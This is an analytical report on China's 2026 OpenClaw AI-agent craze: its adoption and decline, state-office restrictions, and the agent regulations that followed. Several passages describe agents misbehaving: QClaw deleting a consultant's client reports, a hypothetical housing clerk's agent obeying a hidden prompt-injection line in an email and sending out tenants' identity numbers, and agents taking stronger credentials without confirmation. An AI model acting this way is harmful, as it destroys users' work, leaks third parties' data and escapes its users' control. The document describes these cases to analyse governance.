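MiniMax's shares fell on 11 March after Bloomberg's report, but by 14 March they were still 27.4% higher than the previous weekend, according to Gordon. At one point that month the company was worth more than Baidu, whose revenue was over 230 times larger. MiniMax's revenue in 2025 was only $79 million, and more than 70% of it came from abroad. Its share price therefore mostly reflected hopes about future worldwide sales, and is poor evidence of how many people in China were running OpenClaw.

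### What 140 trillion tokens a day can show

China's daily token use rose from 100 trillion at the end of 2025 to 140 trillion in March, as OpenClaw became famous. It is hard to tell how much OpenClaw contributed, because the National Data Administration's total covers all kinds of AI and token use was already growing extremely fast.

China's daily token use grew about a thousandfold in the two years after early 2024, when it was about 100 billion, doubling every two and a half months on average. At that pace, it would have more than doubled between the end of December and late March, but it rose by 40%. The OpenClaw craze does not stand out in the national total, though it may still have had an effect, since growth rates usually fall as a market gets bigger.

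A rough calculation suggests the same. China Innovation Watch cites an estimate that a heavy OpenClaw user can consume 50 million tokens a day. The security company SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active installations in China in mid-March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At that rate, they would together have used about 4 trillion tokens a day, a tenth of the increase. The true number of installations was surely higher, because such counts miss many, but most users were surely not heavy ones.

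On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, Chinese models processed 61% of the tokens used by the ten most popular models on 24 February. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) says the craze has put Chinese models ahead of American ones since March. But they were already ahead on OpenRouter in early February, before the queues in Shenzhen, according to HSBC figures cited by Gordon. OpenRouter handles only a small share of the world's tokens, as Thorbecke pointed out, and not all of its customers are Chinese.

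### Paying to install it, paying to remove it

On a Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, including students, retirees and office workers. Others paid for help, and within weeks one programmer in Beijing had turned a side job into a business with over 100 employees and 7,000 orders. The online marketplace Tmall reported a 40% rise in computer sales in March as people bought separate machines for their agents.

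Many of these people had no particular use for an agent. *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an installation party in a Beijing bar, where an organiser said people were afraid of missing out on something they didn't really understand. Xian Yu, a blogger at the party, expected that at least half the crowd would never use the software because it was too technical.

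The bill often surprised those who did use it. The Wire China reported that some users incurred large charges by leaving agents running in the background. Global Voices translated a cost breakdown by the technology blogger Yuan Guoxing, in which a basic rented server cost 50 to 200 yuan a month and a cheap Chinese model another 30 to 80 yuan, "barely enough to keep it alive". Serious work could cost tens or hundreds of yuan a day, and the best foreign models possibly tens of thousands a month. Yuan was writing to entertain, so bills at the top of that range are probably rare.

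The Shanghai consultant lost reports written for clients when QClaw erased his documents. He told The Wire China that he would "not let AI touch my work computer again". His decision had nothing to do with a government warning, and a state bank might have made the same rule after a similar accident. Some managers were cautious from the start, such as Chery's chairman, who asked staff to wait for training.

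On 14 March, Gordon reported that engineers were offering to uninstall OpenClaw for a fee. Thorbecke added that some were also recovering files that agents had deleted. Gordon and Thorbecke mention only nervous or disappointed customers, though some may have been state employees obeying the notices.

### Who had more lobsters?

In mid-March China was ahead of the United States in SecurityScorecard's count, with 85,000 active installations against 48,900. By 1 September the United States was ahead, according to Capelouto, who gave no numbers. The comparison is imperfect because companies usually produce such counts by scanning internet addresses for computers that respond as OpenClaw does. These scans miss most copies on office laptops but count forgotten servers that still respond. They also record the country of the server, which may not be the country of the user.

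MIIT's security advice in March, which told users not to expose OpenClaw to the internet, would also have lowered the count. Someone who followed it could keep using the agent but no longer appear in the scan. Part of the Chinese decline could therefore reflect the regulators' success in making use safer, not a loss of users.

Nearly all the other measures fell, though they have problems of their own. Most of the figures below come from Miao Zheng (2026), *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里*, an analysis of OpenClaw's decline published on the business site Huxiu, and two come from the ifeng commentary.

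| Measure | At the height | By late summer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly downloads from npm, a code library | Over 1.5 million in mid-March | Back to the level before the craze | Worldwide, and counts updates |
| Visits to OpenClaw's page | About 28.8 million | Under 10 million | A visitor may not be a user |
| New GitHub stars | 5,900 a day in February and March | About 800 a week | A star costs nothing |
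| QClaw users | Several million after a week of testing | No figure | Includes people who tried it once |
| Interest on WeChat | Highest in March | Falling ever since | Measures attention, not use |

The gap between QClaw's "several million" and SecurityScorecard's 85,000 is unusually large. Both could be right, since most QClaw copies would have been on home computers that a scan can't see. But a company also has the most reason to exaggerate the larger number.

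Part of the fall in downloads came from a pause in updates. OpenClaw's developers published 106 stable versions in 230 days, then none for almost seven weeks before a major release on 31 August. Each new version prompts existing users to download the software again, so downloads fall during a pause even if nobody leaves. But new stars had also dropped by about 98%, which a pause in updates can't explain.

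TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026) reported on 24 September that QClaw had stopped accepting new users. Existing users can move to WorkBuddy. Tencent said it was closing QClaw as part of a business adjustment to combine resources and offer a better agent service, according to Zheng Xutong's *腾讯回应QClaw停止运营* (2026).

### Why people stopped

Of the explanations for the drop in visits to OpenClaw's page, higher cost has the clearest date. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped letting people use their Claude subscriptions to run OpenClaw, so they had to buy extra usage or pay for each request. Miao writes that most users had relied on Claude and that their costs at least doubled. Visits to the page halved that month.

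Anthropic's decision probably mattered less in China, where the company does not officially offer its models. Chinese models cost between a fifth and a twentieth as much as American ones, according to OpenRouter estimates cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Yuan's breakdown shows that an agent that runs all day can be expensive even at those prices, but Chinese users had faced that problem from the start. Anthropic's decision better explains the decline in other countries.

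Difficulty is a more convincing explanation for China, though installation was only part of it. The ifeng commentary describes an agent that handled fixed routines well but failed when a web page or document changed its format. Many users spent longer correcting it than the work would have taken by hand. Tencent's QClaw was nearly effortless to install and took orders through an app people already used, but according to the commentary, they still gradually stopped using it after the novelty wore off. The commentary gives no figures for how many stayed, but if it is right, a simpler installer could not have kept people using OpenClaw.

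Meanwhile, better products appeared. Kuaikeji's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026), a July technology news report, attributes the fall in interest partly to Chinese agents that came with their own models and needed no setup. Miao makes a similar argument about office agents, which could do 90% of what a general agent did at a more predictable price. Some enthusiasts switched to Hermes Agent, an American open-source rival that by late August was gaining over ten times as many GitHub stars a week as OpenClaw.

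If replacement was the main cause, OpenClaw's decline is a poor measure of agent use in China. A QClaw user who moves to WorkBuddy still has an agent, and according to ifeng, WorkBuddy still contains OpenClaw's code. Alibaba released another agent product, MuleRun, on 20 May, well after the craze had peaked. Revenue was shifting from curious individuals to companies, which pay regularly and can employ someone to maintain the software.

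Official warnings are the hardest explanation to assess. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) described the March alerts as an attempt to cool the frenzy, so a decline would have been partly what officials wanted. Global Voices reported, without giving numbers, that the warnings pushed many users towards Chinese versions, which they considered safer or more controlled. The ifeng commentary also mentions worries about leaked files, but neither it nor Capelouto, Miao or Kuaikeji blames the state-sector restrictions.

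Tencent gave a commercial reason for closing QClaw, although it could have cited regulation. Chinese writers might have avoided blaming the government, but the ifeng commentary openly says that some other AI products closed because of regulations. Companies also withdrew humanlike agents in July before new rules took effect, and the connection was public.

### Looking for the effect of the restrictions

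The notices went out before 11 March, but downloads peaked in the middle of the month and companies were still launching products in April. This timing gives little reason to think the notices stopped the boom, though they may have taken longer to have an effect, especially if companies had already planned their releases.

A stronger reason for doubt is that interest also collapsed outside China. Kuaikeji used Google Trends, which mostly reflects searches outside China because China blocks Google. Those searches peaked in March and fell sharply from April, the same pattern as on WeChat. A rule about office computers in Chinese banks can't have caused that drop abroad, so something else evidently did, and it probably affected Chinese users too.

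China went from having 1.7 times as many visible OpenClaw installations as the United States to having fewer, so its count fell further or grew more slowly. If the two counts are comparable, something particular to China must explain the difference. Possible explanations include the restrictions, the strength of Chinese substitutes, and the number of people who had installed OpenClaw only because everyone else was doing it.

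None of the published evidence can separate these causes. The notices covered office devices and some phones on office networks, while the public counts mostly cover servers reachable from the public internet. Even if every state bank had removed OpenClaw, SecurityScorecard's total might hardly have changed. The notices probably did reduce use in the offices they covered, because few employees would risk their jobs to keep using it. But the size of that reduction depends on how many people there used OpenClaw before the notices, which is unknown.

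A proper test would compare OpenClaw use before and after March at similar workplaces with different rules, such as a state bank that banned it and one that allowed it with approval. Officials may have some of the data. Bloomberg's sources said that some organisations had to report existing installations. Those reports would show how widely state employees had used OpenClaw before the restrictions, but nobody has published them.

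## What rules for AI agents followed?

After March, Chinese authorities moved from warnings about OpenClaw to policy for AI agents in general. The main document is the Implementation Opinions, which the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued on 8 May 2026. In the same year, China also blocked a takeover and issued agent standards, court guidance and two sets of binding rules. Neither set of rules covers a copy of OpenClaw downloaded onto an office laptop.

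| Measure | Date in 2026 | Whom it binds | Link to OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness trials and standards work at MIIT's research institute | From March | Nobody | Yes |
| Two guides for "OpenClaw-type" agents | April for one, the other undated | Nobody | Yes, by name |
| Order blocking the purchase of Manus | April | The buyer and the seller | None known |
| Implementation Opinions | 8 May | Officials, as an instruction | Indirect |
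| National standard on connecting agents | 26 June | Nobody by itself | None known |
| Measures on humanlike AI services | In force from 15 July | Companies that offer such services | None known |
| Supreme People's Court opinion | 7 September | Guides judges | None known |
| MIIT notice on devices with built-in agents | 6 November | Makers of phones, tablets and wearables | None known |
| Industry pact on agents | November | Its signatories, by promise only | None known |
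| National AI law | Not yet passed | Nobody | None known |

### From one product to a class

The March alerts and the earliest technical work that followed named OpenClaw, but the technical work soon covered similar products too. The Council on Foreign Relations counts the standards work of MIIT's research institute among the responses to OpenClaw. The institute had also announced its trustworthiness trials in March. It cannot compel companies to take part or meet its standards, though a good result may help a company sell its product.

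TC260, the national cybersecurity standards body, then drafted a practice guide for deploying and using "OpenClaw class" agents, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*. In April an industry alliance released guidelines for companies that cover the use of an agent from installation to removal (GMT8 Press' *"OpenClaw Class Intelligent Agent Deployment Risk Management Guide" officially released* (2026)). Both guides are voluntary, but the term "OpenClaw class" removed an ambiguity in the state-sector notices because it plainly applies to Tencent's QClaw as well as to Steinberger's program.

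A standards body also published a 90-page report on agent safety that lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* calls the report a sign of a shift from "ad-hoc warnings about autonomous agents like OpenClaw" towards more systematic governance. This is the most direct statement in any source that the warnings led to the later policy.

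Beijing kept promoting AI over the same weeks. On 21 April, about six weeks after the notices, the State Council called for faster adoption of "smart programming tools" in its opinions on the services sector. Trivium China (2026) interpreted the passage as a nudge to state-owned enterprises to adopt agents.

### What the Implementation Opinions contain

The Implementation Opinions define agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). OpenClaw fits every part of this definition. Because it sets no minimum level of autonomy, much simpler products may fit too.

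Neither the Opinions nor the official explanation of them mentions OpenClaw. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gave phone assistants and cloud-based agents as examples of the products that had prompted the document, and listed privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as the risks. Agencies had described the same dangers in March, but the official presented the document mainly as a way to carry out AI Plus and reach its 70 percent target. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) carried a photograph of OpenClaw running on a phone, though that may only have been a picture editor's choice. OpenClaw probably made the document more urgent, but it can't have been the only cause, since AI Plus had called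 for wider use of agents three months before OpenClaw existed.

By count, the Opinions' 38 numbered measures are mostly about promotion. Nineteen are uses that the agencies want to promote, ten concern security and governance, and the other nine cover technical foundations and industry support.

The security measure that matters most to ordinary users is the agencies' call for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Even when the agent acts alone, the user keeps the right to know about it and the final say.

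The agencies did not assign particular actions to these groups. Geopolitechs asks whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files, submit government forms or approve loans. The Opinions do not answer any of these questions. Which group an action falls into can make a big difference. OpenClaw deletes files without asking in a standard setup. If QClaw had needed authorisation to delete, the Shanghai consultant who lost his clients' reports would have seen a request first.

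Prompt injection is harder to fit into the scheme. In the earlier example, a housing bureau clerk's agent obeys a hidden line in an email and sends out tenants' identity numbers. The clerk had allowed the agent to open the folder and send email, so if authorisation means a list of permissions, the agent stayed within it. If authorisation means permission for a particular purpose, such as answering routine messages, the agent exceeded it. The second meaning gives much better protection but is much harder to program, and the Opinions don't specify which one the agencies meant.

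On supply chains, the agencies ask for tighter management of the models that agents use, the outside services they call and their "extension tools", which would include OpenClaw's skills. The agencies also want to explore a system for sharing warnings. Such a system could have helped against the twelve accounts that Antiy identified in February, because one marketplace could have warned the others to block them.

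The Opinions do not ban foreign AI agents or models. They encourage Chinese companies and universities to join open-source projects on agent frameworks, and they ask Chinese open-source communities to make agents work with open-source chips, operating systems and models. Geopolitechs sees this as part of a long-standing effort to avoid dependence on foreign technology.

The agencies also propose to explore registration platforms, where each agent would have a digital identity and a declaration of what it can do. A company could look up an unfamiliar agent's developer and safety certificates before giving the agent access to its systems. Registration differs from filing, in which a supplier reports a product to a regulator.

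The 19 promoted uses cover most of the economy. Two are in research, five in industry, three in consumption, four in public welfare and five in what the agencies call social governance. They include diagnosing crop pests, explaining medical reports to patients, pursuing unpaid wages, reviewing evidence for courts and evaluating bids for public contracts. Another is helping with online moderation and "public opinion guidance". The government uses include helping with administrative approvals, which the "Government Lobster" in Futian had been doing since March.

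### An office assistant and a loan agent

The Opinions propose stricter treatment for riskier uses. This might mean treating a bank's agent that reads loan applications and recommends a decision more strictly than an assistant that sorts files and emails summaries. Both are agents under the definition, and the agencies promote both, since the 19 uses include office work and checks on credit risk.

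The office assistant belongs in the lighter tier, which covers office work and daily entertainment. Its supplier would assess its own compliance, report some information and follow the rules of the platform that distributes the assistant. The employer might let the assistant sort files without approval, require authorisation for every email to an outsider, and allow only a person to delete anything.

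The loan agent would almost certainly fall under the stricter tier, for "sensitive sectors and key industries". The CAC and the financial regulators would decide whether banks may use agents for this work, and for which steps. They might allow an agent to check an applicant's documents but not to approve the loan. The supplier might then have to file the product and submit it for testing. If a serious fault appeared later, regulators could seek a recall. The agencies don't explain how a software recall would work, but the supplier would presumably switch the agent off or force an update.

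The agencies do not specify which sectors are sensitive. They support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, but do not mention finance among them. Geopolitechs still expects agents that assess financial risk to need much stricter filing, testing and auditing than office tools.

The Opinions also leave a gap in the loan example, because they give final authority to the user, which is the bank. An applicant who is turned down has to rely on older law. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people refuse a decision that has a major effect on them if a company made it by automated means alone.

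The hardest case is an office assistant on a bank employee's computer, the situation officials faced in March. The Opinions treat an agent according to its use and possible impact, so the same copy of Tencent's WorkBuddy could count as low-risk when it books a meeting room and high-risk when it opens a customer's account. They have no rule for software that does both. A cautious bank would probably treat every use as high-risk or keep its March restriction.

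### Why the Opinions are not enforceable

The Opinions are only a policy opinion, so they create no penalties and do not bind companies or the public. Caixin's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) calls them guidelines and a policy framework, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them "high-level opinions".

The firmest wording concerns filing, testing and recall in sensitive sectors. Even there, regulators are to act in accordance with laws, regulations and security standards, so an official would need authority from another text to order a recall. Much of the rest is a research programme. The agencies will "explore" registration platforms, blockchain records of agents' behaviour, supply-chain warnings and a system for evaluating security. They will also speed up research into policies and ethical standards,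 which suggests they expected the actual rules to come later.

State bodies have more reason to pay attention to the document. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, said it addressed governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platform companies, and gave them rules for pilots, testing and rollout, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. If he is right, some of the organisations that told staff in March not to install OpenClaw received instructions two months later on how to introduce agents.

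The translated text of the Opinions gives no date of entry into force. Some summaries mistakenly say that they became enforceable on 15 July, the date on which separate measures on humanlike AI services took effect. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao presents new rules on AI ethics, agents and humanlike AI together as developments of July 2026, although the Opinions came out in May. The Chinese word for agent, *zhinengti*, adds to the confusion because it also describes the customised chatbot characters that several companies withdrew in July.

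### Binding rules for artificial companions

The measures on humanlike services do bind companies. The CAC and four other government bodies drew them up. They apply to services that imitate human personality and communication "to provide sustained emotional interaction" (quoted in Chen, *Are we human?*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as examples.

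Providers must detect emotional distress and step in during a crisis (Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026)). They must show a reminder to anyone who has used the service for more than two hours without a break, and they may not keep a conversation going to stop a user from leaving. A provider needs a security assessment when it launches a service, makes a major technical change, or passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the University of Cologne's *Love, Simulated*. The final version of the rules also bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, but it softened several other requirements, according to AI Safety in China.

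Tencent removed customised agents from its Yuanbao app in June. ByteDance told users on 3 July that it would close the same feature in Doubao on 15 July. It gave "product function adjustments" as its reason. On 4 July, Alibaba announced that it would close Qwen's humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July. The three competitors probably had related reasons for dropping the same feature within weeks of each other.

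The companies went further than the measures required by removing all user-made characters. These included tutors and work assistants, although the measures exclude tools for education, work and research unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. Removing every character was easier for the companies than checking a huge number of them individually, and a mistake could have led to a penalty. Some users protested at losing their chat histories, according to Stanciuc.

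These measures do not cover an OpenClaw agent that sorts files. They could apply if a company offered the agent to the public as a companion, but no source suggests that officials wrote them with OpenClaw in mind.

### Identity codes and new phones

On 26 June the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees national standards, released China's first national standard for connecting agents to one another. Cao reported that it has seven parts, ranging from the overall architecture to the creation of identity codes and the use of tools. If one company's travel agent program asks another company's program to book a hotel room, the identity code should let the hotel's system check which agent is asking. The standard is also supposed to save companies money by letting them use standard components and develop products faster.

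A national standard in China is voluntary unless the government designates it as mandatory, and Cao describes this one as a guideline. Regulators can still give a voluntary standard force by making compliance a condition for something a company needs. MIIT moved toward doing this on 6 November, when it issued a notice on phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with preinstalled agents.

MIIT calls the document a notice, but it binds manufacturers because a new phone needs the ministry's network access permit before it can be sold in China. During the tests for that permit, manufacturers must now show that the agent works properly with the device, and the device must undergo a fraud-risk assessment (National Business Daily). A manufacturer that later makes a major change must report it to MIIT and have the device tested as required. Agents on these devices should also have a unique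 identity code "with reference to" the national standards, a weaker wording that leaves some room for other designs.

According to Xinhua, the notice also requires manufacturers to get an expert evaluation before they send a major agent upgrade to phones already in use, and MIIT wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. A bank could then refuse to let a phone's agent make transfers through its app, even if the customer wanted it to.

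Shanghai Securities News wrote that agent devices had come under systematic network access rules for the first time. It explained that agents were starting to carry out tasks before they were reliable enough to do so in an open environment. People's Daily Online linked the notice to a warning from the China Industrial Internet Research Institute about agents that find and use more powerful credentials without the user's confirmation and leave no record of approval. OpenClaw's critics had made similar points in March. But the notice deals with phone manufacturers and buyers of preinstalled agents, so it does little about people installing OpenClaw on their laptops, which is what worried officials in March.

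In November, twenty organisations, including MIIT's research institute, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Douyin (ByteDance's Chinese video platform), launched a self-discipline pact at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to People's Daily Online. It covers trust between agents and the infrastructure for connecting them. The Implementation Opinions had asked large companies to write such rules for themselves, and the pact is one of the clearer signs that companies acted on that request. In September the government had also issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets out principles (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)).

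### Who pays when an agent does damage?

On 7 September the Supreme People's Court partly answered the question of who is responsible for an agent's actions, in a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. The opinion covers fault, platform liability and what each side has to prove, and relies on existing laws such as the Civil Code, according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). It is guidance for judges, not a new law, but lower courts normally follow the top court. That should make their rulings more consistent, since Chinese courts had sometimes reached different results in AI cases (Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*).

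The court chose a fault-based approach for generative AI that exists only as software. Under this approach, a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe compared with its user. The standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as a robot.

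If the Shanghai consultant had sued Tencent over the files that QClaw erased, he would have had to show both that the files were gone and that Tencent had been careless, perhaps by letting the agent permanently delete documents without asking him. The commentary would have helped him, since an agent that acts alone calls for more care from its supplier than a chatbot that only gives advice.

Someone who had installed the original OpenClaw would probably have a weaker case. Its developers are abroad and give the code away, and the company behind the language model only answered requests. MIIT's March advice on permissions and confirming important actions was not binding, but it could still affect who pays, because a defendant could cite it as evidence that the user had been careless.

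### The blocked sale of Manus

The strictest known decision about agents in 2026 came in April, when China's office for reviewing the security of foreign investment blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. China Policy, which does not name the buyer, interprets the order as a sign that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive. The buyer was presumably Meta, the American owner of Facebook, which had announced a deal for Manus in December 2025. Manus had Chinese founders but had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

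The Manus order binds the companies involved, and no source connects it with OpenClaw. OpenClaw was foreign software that Chinese people were bringing into their offices, while Manus was technology with Chinese origins that was passing to foreign owners. Concern about leaked bank records would explain the OpenClaw notices, and worry about losing talent and technology would explain the Manus order, but neither would explain both. Treating the two cases as evidence of a single policy on foreign agents is therefore risky.

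### Towards an AI law

China still has no comprehensive AI law, although officials have promised throughout 2026 to speed up work on one. The State Council's legislative plan for the year called for faster progress on AI legislation, and in March the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up research on it. TMTPost reported that on 31 July the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, promised to accelerate the AI law itself and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

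On 3 November another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, gave more detail. According to Caixin, Wang said China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, together with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Safety standards and ethical rules would cover an AI system's whole life cycle. The statement is not binding, gives no date for a draft and has no known link to OpenClaw. Legal scholars have been writing unofficial drafts of an AI law, including one from a group based at Nanjing University and another from Zhejiang University.

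A revised regulation may affect agents sooner. In early July the CAC published a draft update of the 2000 rules on internet information services. Providers would need approval from the telecoms authorities, and serious offenders could lose the right to operate. Wang Limei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told China Central Television that such services now include agents, which suggests that companies offering agents online would have to comply. As a State Council regulation, the final version would carry more legal weight than the measures on artificial companions. Consultation closed on 2 August, and there is no sign yet of a final text.

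The lawyer Wang Xinrui thinks narrow laws can deal with typical risks while products are still changing quickly. The binding rules of 2026 are similarly narrow. One set covers artificial companions, and another covers phones and similar devices.

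## Was this a contradiction, a division of labour, or ordinary caution?

In March 2026, Chinese authorities kept OpenClaw out of many state offices while city districts offered money to people who built on it. Some commentators see a contradiction, because the Communist Party wants growth from AI but fears losing control. Others describe a division of labour, in which the central government sets limits while local governments experiment and compete. The state may also only have been careful with risky software, as many employers in other countries were. More than one of these explanations can be true, so it helps to look for facts that fit only one of them.

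### Growth against control

In its first report on the notices, Bloomberg wrote that Beijing was concerned about losing control of a potentially ground-breaking technology, as well as about security. It recalled the Party's earlier campaign against internet companies such as Alibaba, which officials saw as a threat because they held so much data and had become so much a part of daily life. An agent that can read a person's files, mailbox and messages could make its supplier even more powerful.

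Kalyani (2026), a policy fellow at the Indian Institute of Science, puts the argument most strongly in *Raising a Lobster*. She writes that China is betting it can have both the productivity of autonomous AI and the political control on which the Party's legitimacy depends. Kalyani calls this bet "a contradiction in terms", because the Party most fears the openness that makes agents powerful.

According to a Carnegie Endowment study (2025), the Party uses technology as an engine of growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. Regulation was light from 2017 to early 2020. Regulators then cracked down, at a time when Chinese companies dominated facial recognition and the economy grew by 8.4% in 2021. ChatGPT's release and an economic slump reversed the trend. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of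 all their training data, which was effectively impossible, but it softened the rules by July after scholars and companies objected.

Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China has had strong AI companies and a weak economy, and these conditions push policy in opposite directions. If officials felt confident enough to restrict OpenClaw but too worried about growth to restrict it much, mixed signals would be expected. But almost any policy would fit that explanation. The theory is more informative about the earlier periods, when both conditions pushed policy in the same direction and the evidence could have clearly contradicted it.

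### Does the comparison with Alibaba hold?

In a campaign against technology firms between 2020 and 2022, the authorities suspended the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. They also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some companies. The campaign cost technology firms more than $1 trillion in market value, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview with the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang. Zhang saw few if any benefits and thought the campaign had strengthened the dominant companies it was supposed to restrain.

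Nothing similar happened in March 2026. The notices told state employees not to install OpenClaw, but private use stayed legal and companies kept releasing products. No published report describes a fine or a forced withdrawal over OpenClaw. If officials had feared a company becoming too embedded in people's lives, Tencent should have worried them far more than a free program on a clerk's laptop, because Tencent was connecting agents to WeChat. Yet Tencent launched three OpenClaw products that month.

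A closer precedent from 2023 also involved Tencent and foreign AI. By February of that year, Chinese authorities had forbidden Tencent and Ant to integrate ChatGPT into their platforms, even through other companies' apps (Zhang, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). They later ordered Apple to remove about a hundred AI chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Beijing was evidently willing to shut out a popular foreign AI product.

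The likely reason for the difference is that Chinese companies could change OpenClaw. ChatGPT was a foreign service that answered users directly, beyond the reach of Chinese censors. By contrast, Chinese companies swapped OpenClaw's foreign AI model for a domestic one, so that data stayed on servers in China or the user's own machine. Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China’s local governments* judged that this should address many of Beijing's concerns about data security. These versions, which Kalyani also mentions, weaken the claim of a contradiction in terms because they let the Party have agents without giving up control over which models they used or where the data went.

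Supporters of the comparison could reply that it is too early to judge. According to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*, Zhang has described a pattern in which Chinese regulation starts out relaxed, suddenly turns strict and then relaxes again. Alibaba and Tencent grew freely for years before 2020, so the absence of a crackdown on agent companies in the spring doesn't rule out a later one. But the possibility of a later crackdown isn't evidence of what officials wanted in March.

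The case for a contradiction is strongest for state-owned firms. AI Plus calls for agents in finance, while the notices told the largest state banks to keep the best-known agent off office computers. But a bank could follow both policies by choosing a safer agent or running one on an isolated machine, so the aims were compatible, though hard to combine.

### Limits from Beijing, experiments in the districts

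Lu Xu, an expert on Chinese law at Lancaster University, sees the mixture of subsidies and warnings as a normal way to make policy. Xu told Domino Theory that the central government sets the direction for AI and defines its legal, ethical and political boundaries, while local governments have room to encourage innovation. Beijing can observe the results before deciding what to adopt nationally. China has made policy this way since the reforms of the 1980s, and Shenzhen, one of the first special economic zones, grew out of such a trial.

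Rivalry drives the process. Xu described Jiangsu province as under pressure from neighbouring Zhejiang, whose capital, Hangzhou, is home to DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree. The OpenClaw subsidies fit that description, since three of the six packages came from places in Jiangsu and a fourth from a district of Hangzhou.

Xu thinks central regulators also experiment by issuing a rule and revising it if it causes trouble. Xu's example was a clause in the draft measures on humanlike AI that would have stopped companies from simulating elderly users' relatives. "It's just a rule. We can change it," Xu said. The draft gave no reason for the clause and did not define "elderly".

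Qiheng Chen, a non-resident fellow at the Asia Society, added that regulators enforce rules selectively, watching large AI companies closely and mostly sparing start-ups, for which compliance is a heavier burden. Chen thought Beijing wanted to leave enough space for innovation and adoption, and that regulation could follow "once the technology settles into the next phase". This helps explain why private developers could go on building with OpenClaw, but not the notices, which applied to the state's own staff rather than to AI companies of any size.

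Trivium China calls the combination of faster development and stronger security a "familiar dual-track playbook". The phrase describes May's Implementation Opinions well, since three agencies set out both aims in them. In March, however, Trivium had titled its briefing on CNCERT's alert *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). Observers at that point had less reason to think that anyone had planned the two tracks together.

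### How good an experiment was it?

The division between a cautious centre and adventurous localities has exceptions. The state-backed National Supercomputing Internet Platform promoted OpenClaw by giving its users free tokens, while the city of Wuxi attached stricter conditions to the software than some national agencies recommended.

The subsidies were also poorly designed for learning which kinds of support work. Cheng found the tools in all six packages nearly identical. If one district had paid for computing, another had paid for training and a third had offered no subsidy, officials could have compared the results. With such similar packages, they would struggle to tell which subsidy worked, or whether any did.

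An official in an eastern province gave Nikkei Asia a less flattering explanation. "I think a lot of these moves are simply following the trend," she said. Everything now had to involve AI, she explained, and a government that didn't talk about it might seem to lag behind. Her city had an AI task force with nine working groups and was preparing its own OpenClaw policies. A year earlier it had "frantically" promoted DeepSeek, but staff had since moved mostly to ByteDance's Doubao. This is one anonymous official's account, but it explains the speed and similarity of the packages better than a desire to test something does.

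Even a genuine trial might mislead Beijing. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) studied the country's policy experiments since 1980 and found that over 80% favoured more economically developed localities. Local politicians also put in extra resources to make the experiments succeed, which the rest of the country could not match when the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results. The version published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2025 reported the same three patterns.

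Longgang, Huawei's home district, is a favourable location. If free installations and cheap offices produced successful companies there, an inland county without engineers or investors could still expect much less from the same policy. The official who spoke to Nikkei Asia said that even her province as a whole had little industrial foundation for AI.

Wang and Yang's findings weaken the assumption that letting districts subsidise OpenClaw was a sound way to find out what to do about it. They don't refute Xu, since a country can rely on local experiments and still learn the wrong lessons from them.

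### Could this explanation be wrong?

The division-of-labour explanation seems to fit almost any response to OpenClaw. It fits what happened, when districts offered subsidies and ministries issued warnings. But if Beijing had banned the software everywhere, a supporter of this explanation could have said that the centre had seen enough and ended the experiment. If nobody had issued a warning, the supporter could have said that it was too early for limits.

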